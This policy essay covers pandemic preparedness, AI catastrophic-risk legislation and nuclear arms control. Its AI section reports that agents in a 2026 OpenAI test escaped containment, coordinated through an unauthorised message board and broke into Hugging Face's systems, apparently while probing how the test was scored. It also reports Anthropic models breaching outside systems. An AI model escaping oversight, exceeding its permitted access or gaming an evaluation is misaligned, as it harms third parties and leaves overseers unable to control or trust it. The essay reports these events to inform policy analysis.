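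Evidence supports monitoring travellers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested about 16,000 volunteers at four airports between September 2021 and January 2022. It found one new branch of the Omicron variant a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and another 43 days before. But the programme first tested for the COVID-19 virus and sequenced only the positive samples, so it did not show that metagenomic sequencing would have found an unknown virus. Early warning saves lives only if officials act on it, and they may hesitate to close schools because of a few unfamiliar genetic fragments.

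### Protection that works against any pathogen

Masks, filters and ultraviolet lamps can protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it, so governments can buy them in advance. A respirator is a close-fitting mask, and the common N95 type filters out at least 95% of test particles. Reusable rubber respirators cost more but can last for years, so they suit a stockpile for essential workers. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, while officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion for a year of a severe pandemic.

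The trial evidence for N95 respirators is weaker than their filtration figures suggest. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear either medical masks or N95s while caring for COVID-19 patients. About 10.5% of the medical-mask group caught COVID-19, compared with 9.3% of the N95 group. The result is compatible with N95s being much better or somewhat worse than medical masks. Workers could also catch the virus at home or in a canteen, where the trial's masks did not protect them.

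In a far larger trial, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in villages in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults in total. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Because most people in those villages still went without masks, the trial is weak evidence of what constant use would achieve. Neither trial tested the measure that matters most in a catastrophe, well-fitted respirators worn by frightened and highly motivated workers, and nobody could ethically test it against a lethal pathogen.

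Cleaning the air requires less effort from people. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in shared areas of four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9% less common with the units on, which could easily be chance, although a secondary analysis found a clearer fall of 12%. Residents also spent time in their bedrooms, which had no units.

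Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so lamps can shine directly on occupied rooms within exposure limits. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps cut the level in the air by 98% within five minutes. They calculated that this was equivalent to replacing the air 184 times an hour. The CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour. The chamber had no people in it, and no trial has yet shown that far-ultraviolet lamps reduce infections. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and is a greater concern in poorly ventilated rooms.

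### Vaccines and drugs in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 governments endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In 2020, regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

Most of the time saved in developing a vaccine has to come from work done before the outbreak. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, supports prototype vaccines against families of viruses, so that developers facing a new member of a family would only have to adapt one. Regulators can agree trial designs in advance, and manufacturers can keep adaptable factories running. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine in 100 days would have prevented about 8 million deaths. In August 2025, however,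 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, one of the fastest technologies.

Even a successful 100-day programme would leave time for a virus to spread widely. If infections doubled every week, 100 infections on the first day would become about 2 million by day 100, and countries would still have to make and distribute the doses. Respirators and clean air have to protect people until the doses arrive. Treatments may take longer than vaccines, because drugs are harder to adapt to a new virus. American regulators authorised Paxlovid, an antiviral pill for COVID-19, a year after the first vaccines.

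### The Pandemic Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO release in Africa Global Village, explains that countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex covering pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is outside the process.

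Under the planned exchange in the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of it free. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that they would then be unable to show which company had used their data, and so would have no claim to the vaccines. Anonymous access is quicker for scientists, but a country that expects nothing in return has less reason to report an outbreak promptly.

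Negotiators missed the original May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In September they were still debating which pathogens the annex should cover and who should run its laboratories and databases (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

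The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

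Talks on a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. Verification is harder than for nuclear weapons because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Supporters reply that inspections would still make a large weapons programme riskier to hide. The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to look at the problem again, but it has not produced a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump proposed one based on AI but did not explain how it would work.

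### What AI changes

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening (described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). They warned that AI could help people overcome the lack of knowledge that has kept biological weapons out of reach of most who might want them. Governments can also regulate AI models, but screening has the advantage of applying at a physical step that malicious users would still have to pass, whichever model they used.

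AI could also make the screening less effective. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known dangers, and design software can produce a protein that works like a toxin but has a different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on computers and found that screening programs missed many redesigned toxins. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

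The best direct evidence on whether chatbots help beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Active Site. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They spent the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks chosen to represent steps in producing a virus. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

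These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated typical improvement was about 1.4 times, with a range from somewhat worse to more than twice as good.

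The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. Much of the difficulty was manual skill, which written advice conveys poorly. But newer models may diagnose failed experiments better, and participants might use them better with practice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial also left out trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model that supplies the knowledge they lack.

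## Policies against catastrophe from AI

AI could contribute to a catastrophe if criminals or terrorists misuse it, if developers lose control of a system, or if militaries use it in war, including in decisions about nuclear weapons. Most laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, deal with misuse and loss of control. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the main American bill exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so military use is mostly left to diplomacy.

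### The intrusions of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills internally, and concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

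OpenAI's agents escaped a system meant to contain them and carried out an attack, and the company took a week to identify them as the source. This is strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents for a while, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Dozens of members of Congress were soon promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strict limits on AI, thinks the attack and the resignation built more support in Congress than anything else did.

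### How SB 1047 became SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of $500 million in damage.

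Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reports, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around several of these ideas. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

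SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it does not address Newsom's objection about size. It drops the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

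The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fifty deaths is far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million, so companies have to plan for disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe. But each company chooses its own safety thresholds, so it can comply by following a weak framework. The reporting duty also has a gap, because loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's attack on another company's servers would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

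### Faster reports and outside audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits.

An auditor can discover that a company is ignoring its own plan, which few outsiders could do otherwise. The audit is less useful if the plan is poor, or if the company can replace an auditor who finds too much. Auditors also need ways to understand what they are inspecting. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits for every frontier developer, warns in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

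### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Commission has stronger powers than any American state. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

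The Commission can threaten a company with the loss of a very large market, but it has far less power over models that the company doesn't sell there. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test in the United States. A developer could lose control of a model months before releasing it and still comply with every European rule at release.

### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills on AI on 23 July 2026. The Frontier Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate how companies manage risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, focuses on stopping a system that has gone wrong. The table compares the bills as introduced.

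| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used over $100 million of computing |
| Main duties | Publish safety information, report incidents, undergo audits | Keep the ability to suspend or shut down the system; report incidents within 15 days |
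| Emergency power | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The homeland security secretary can order a shutdown or lesser measures after an incident |
| Highest civil fines | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |

The Frontier Act has three tiers of requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). All frontier developers would have to report incidents and publish a risk report when they release a model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and have a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a federally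 licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

Verifiers would judge whether an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. They would need the kind of probability estimate that RAND declined to give. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the tolerable chance of extinction depended mostly on one assumption about how people value wealth, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI model.

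Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would need no framework, audit or verifier. The Act lets officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, officials could not extend the rules to cover those models.

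The bill is better designed for incidents like the one in July. It makes any loss of control reportable, even if no one is hurt. The commerce secretary could act before a disaster and restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding of danger.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by contrast, requires the secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred. The definition covers accidents that kill at least 10 people or cost $100 million, interference with a shutdown order, and a model's concealment of its actions from a monitor. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the bill would not have applied. The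 government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

That ambiguity is awkward because the sponsors cite the attack as a reason for the bill. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), they also say that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. A clear emergency power would be better than a law written for another purpose. But a shutdown duty does little about models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are free to download, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills, because the Frontier Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a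 model over imminent catastrophic risk.

### Licences and bans

A licensing system, unlike either bill, would make a company get permission before it trains a model, and would require it to show that the model was safe. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aviation. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of tests and crash investigations, while an AI regulator would have no agreed test for whether a highly capable model will stay under control. The regulator could refuse every application until such a test exists, which amounts to a ban, or rely on tests that a dangerous model might pass.

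Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that can outperform or overpower people, and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down, and getting into secured systems without authorisation, which existing agents have already done. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on how many criteria a system must meet and how well.

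### The fight over state laws

The Frontier Act would preempt, or override, parts of the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of state law it means.

Congress and the White House had already tried broader ways to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The administration also lobbied state legislators. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it called a Utah transparency bill "unfixable" in February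 2026, and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent.

The Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the Frontier Act, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Obernolte and Trahan released it as a draft in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, made a similar complaint at a December debate. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules cost small companies most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,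 2026).

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This would set a minimum standard while letting states respond to new dangers. It would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which most of them wanted to avoid. Someone would have to decide whether a state law that requires faster reports but fewer audits is "more protective".

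### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that they have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. If they all vote together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto in a full Congress, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

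An ambitious law on AI safety is therefore unlikely unless Trump agrees to it or many Republicans break with him. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weak evidence of a mandate on catastrophic risk, because many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue.

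The Congress that received these bills ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed. Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and without him the bill could lose its best chance of winning Republican votes. The kill switch bill may be easier to pass, because Trump has spoken in favour of such switches.

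Wiblin expects Congress to achieve more through hearings, Senate confirmations and bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Committee leaders have already begun to argue over who should be in charge. Some have lobbied against a House select committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

### Export controls on chips

Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the rules to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped.

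Support for tighter controls grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling chips, which denies wrongdoing. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They would:

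- ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad
- require a way to track exported chips
- limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and make foreign suppliers get American permission to service restricted machines

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings scholar who thinks Trump will have to sign it because he wants the military spending.

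Enforcement has been poor. Smugglers can evade even strict conditions by shipping chips through a third country, and Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A congressional committee found that the Commerce Department had shared its planned conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia, which then asked Chinese buyers for comments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* also relays a report that a Chinese university with military ties bought H200 chips in October despite being on an American blacklist.

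Opponents argue that controls give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls and says it survived the scandal. Controls are most useful for gaining time, which reduces catastrophic risk only if American companies use it to make their models safer. They do not directly address accidents at American companies, where the 2026 intrusions began.

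### Liability and insurance

Legislators could also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and Trahan has proposed another. Liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which safety measures work, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out.

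Legal liability gives a company too little reason to avoid disasters that would cause more damage than the company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion in damage, victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. After a true catastrophe, there might be no working courts. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Judges would then have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, which is hard to do fairly.

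Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless developers more and might inspect them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides a precedent. It requires owners of American nuclear plants to carry private insurance and to share any costs of a large accident that exceed that coverage, and it caps their total liability. But insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has almost no record of large ones. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies. If Congress made insurance compulsory, the government might have to cover the largest losses, which would weaken developers' incentive to be careful.

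### The White House accord and a negotiated slowdown

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later Trump rejected the idea and called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax", but at the end of the month he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, and it sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

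Companies find it difficult to slow down alone, because they may lose customers and researchers to competitors that don't. Competitors who agree to delay their products could also face antitrust claims. Governments could solve both problems by setting the same limit for everyone. Wiblin wants them to do so while models are near human ability, so that companies have time to test whether they can trust the models. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development.

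If the United States alone slowed AI development, China could catch up or take the lead. A treaty could prevent that, but each side would need to check the other's compliance. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of power, and chip tracking could help them count the chips inside. They would find it much harder to detect better training methods or work spread across many small sites. Wiblin thinks export controls would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. The controls could also convince Chinese officials that the United States wants an advantage more than safety.

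The United States and China have started with something smaller than an agreement to slow down. After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The incident channel could be useful even without a broader agreement. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power station, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

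### Limits now, transparency first or neither

People who want immediate binding limits think companies may soon build systems nobody can control. Wiblin believes AI could do all AI research by 2027, and thinks that without a slowdown the result is more likely than not to be a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that continuing is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". On this view transparency is far too weak, because a company could publish a truthful but frightening report and release the model the next day.

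Those who would start with transparency rules reply that nobody yet knows which limits would work. A bad rule could push developers to do whatever passes an official test without reducing the real danger. They argue that laws requiring reports and audits are easier to pass and would give legislators evidence for better rules. The case for waiting depends largely on whether the evidence will improve. If Purser is right that oversight gets harder as models improve, later legislators could know more about past accidents but less about the systems they have to regulate.

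Opponents of regulation stress its cost and the race with China, and some distrust the people who warn about AI. Taylor Budowich, who leads a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, dismissed calls for regulation as "naked political activism" in a Wall Street Journal article. Coxon denied that anyone had put him up to resigning. Self-interest is a reasonable worry, because large companies can afford rules that would burden a small rival. But the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of anyone's motives, and the frontier bills apply their heaviest duties only to a few very large companies.

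The most specific estimate of the cost comes from Schruers's trade group, which claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe.

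Suppose laws on catastrophic risk did cost society $600 billion. At $10 million per life, they would break even if they cut the chance of an event that killed 34 million Americans by about 1 in 570. Transparency alone might not achieve that reduction, but someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate for AI would expect a law that gave developers real control over their models to exceed it easily. The published laws and bills would cost far less, so they could be worthwhile with a much smaller effect.

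### Planning for an AI emergency

The July attack lasted three days, and OpenAI needed another week to trace it to its own agents. Both SB 53 and the kill switch bill normally allow 15 days for an incident report, which is reasonable for learning from an accident but much too slow for stopping one. New York allows 72 hours, and the Frontier Act gives verifiers the same time to refer an imminent danger to the commerce secretary. These limits are better, but agents can do a great deal of damage in three days.

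An emergency plan must specify who can order a shutdown and what happens afterwards. If hospitals, banks and water companies all depend on one model, turning it off could cause a second emergency. The kill switch bill would require the secretary to take this into account and to consider graduated steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

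These powers work only while the company controls the computers running the model. Stopping a system that had copied itself elsewhere would require help from cloud providers, telephone companies and foreign governments. Planners should therefore start with ways to contain a system's deployment, as Mengesha and colleagues' early ratings also suggest.

In November, members of both parties in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. It intends to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress, but it has no power to give orders. Wiblin wants specialists to draft strong legislation before the next serious incident, because Congress may then be willing to act within days. He expects many of the legislators to be new to the subject, and the public to be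 angry enough to want AI companies punished. A bill written in advance would give legislators something more carefully designed to vote for.

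## Policies against nuclear war

A nuclear war could start because a leader chose it, or because someone mistook a false alarm for an attack. Policies against it try to make war less likely, to prevent a launch by error or in haste, and to limit the damage once war has begun. Only governments can limit or stand down the weapons, but private donors pay for many of the unofficial talks between rival countries.

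### Arms control after New START

Arms control treaties limit each side's weapons and let each side check on the other. The checks matter because a government that can't see its rival's forces tends to plan for the worst. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic (long-range) warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

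The New START treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits if the United States did the same. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump rejected the offer. The Russian government says it never received a reply, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

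The table gives estimates for January 2026 from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute. "Usable" warheads include those in storage, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
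| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 54 during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, partly because analysts raised their estimate based on new information.

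The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China, whose arsenal is growing faster than any other. China has long replied that the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, should cut their arsenals first. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either of them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

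Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set out no steps towards limits. China and the United States had last held arms control talks in November 2023, and China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes as a hopeful sign that Xi's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first.

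Kimball calls the outcome "woefully insufficient". He points out that these three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. A freeze would be simpler to negotiate than cuts, but China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage. Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but without inspectors they couldn't be sure how many warheads each missile carried.

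The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious option is for all three to observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could easily agree to this because it would probably stay below the limit even if it filled every launcher it has, but for the same reason the limit would do little to slow its build-up.

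### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It carried text rather than speech, so each leader could write in his own language and the other side had time to translate and think.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent aircraft to help. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war against Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the planes were going and why. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt's president.

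The two countries later added nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, officials used the centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia. These cases show that leaders have found the links useful, although nobody can know what would have happened without them.

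A hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Some Chinese officials also worry that a dependable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

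Hotlines can also fail because the person who answers may have no authority or may not believe the message. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has compiled a database of hoax calls between leaders, which shows why a crisis line needs a way to prove who is speaking. In its study *Call me, maybe?*, Founders Pledge sees hotlines as a tool for ending a nuclear war as well as preventing one. Keeping a line working during a nuclear war is much harder technically, because explosions could destroy the cables and ground stations. Better equipment would still not make China answer, so the two governments also need to agree on when and how they would use the line.

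### Track 2 dialogues

Track 2 dialogues are talks between non-officials of rival states, such as scientists and retired generals, who can discuss ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines whether the conferences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

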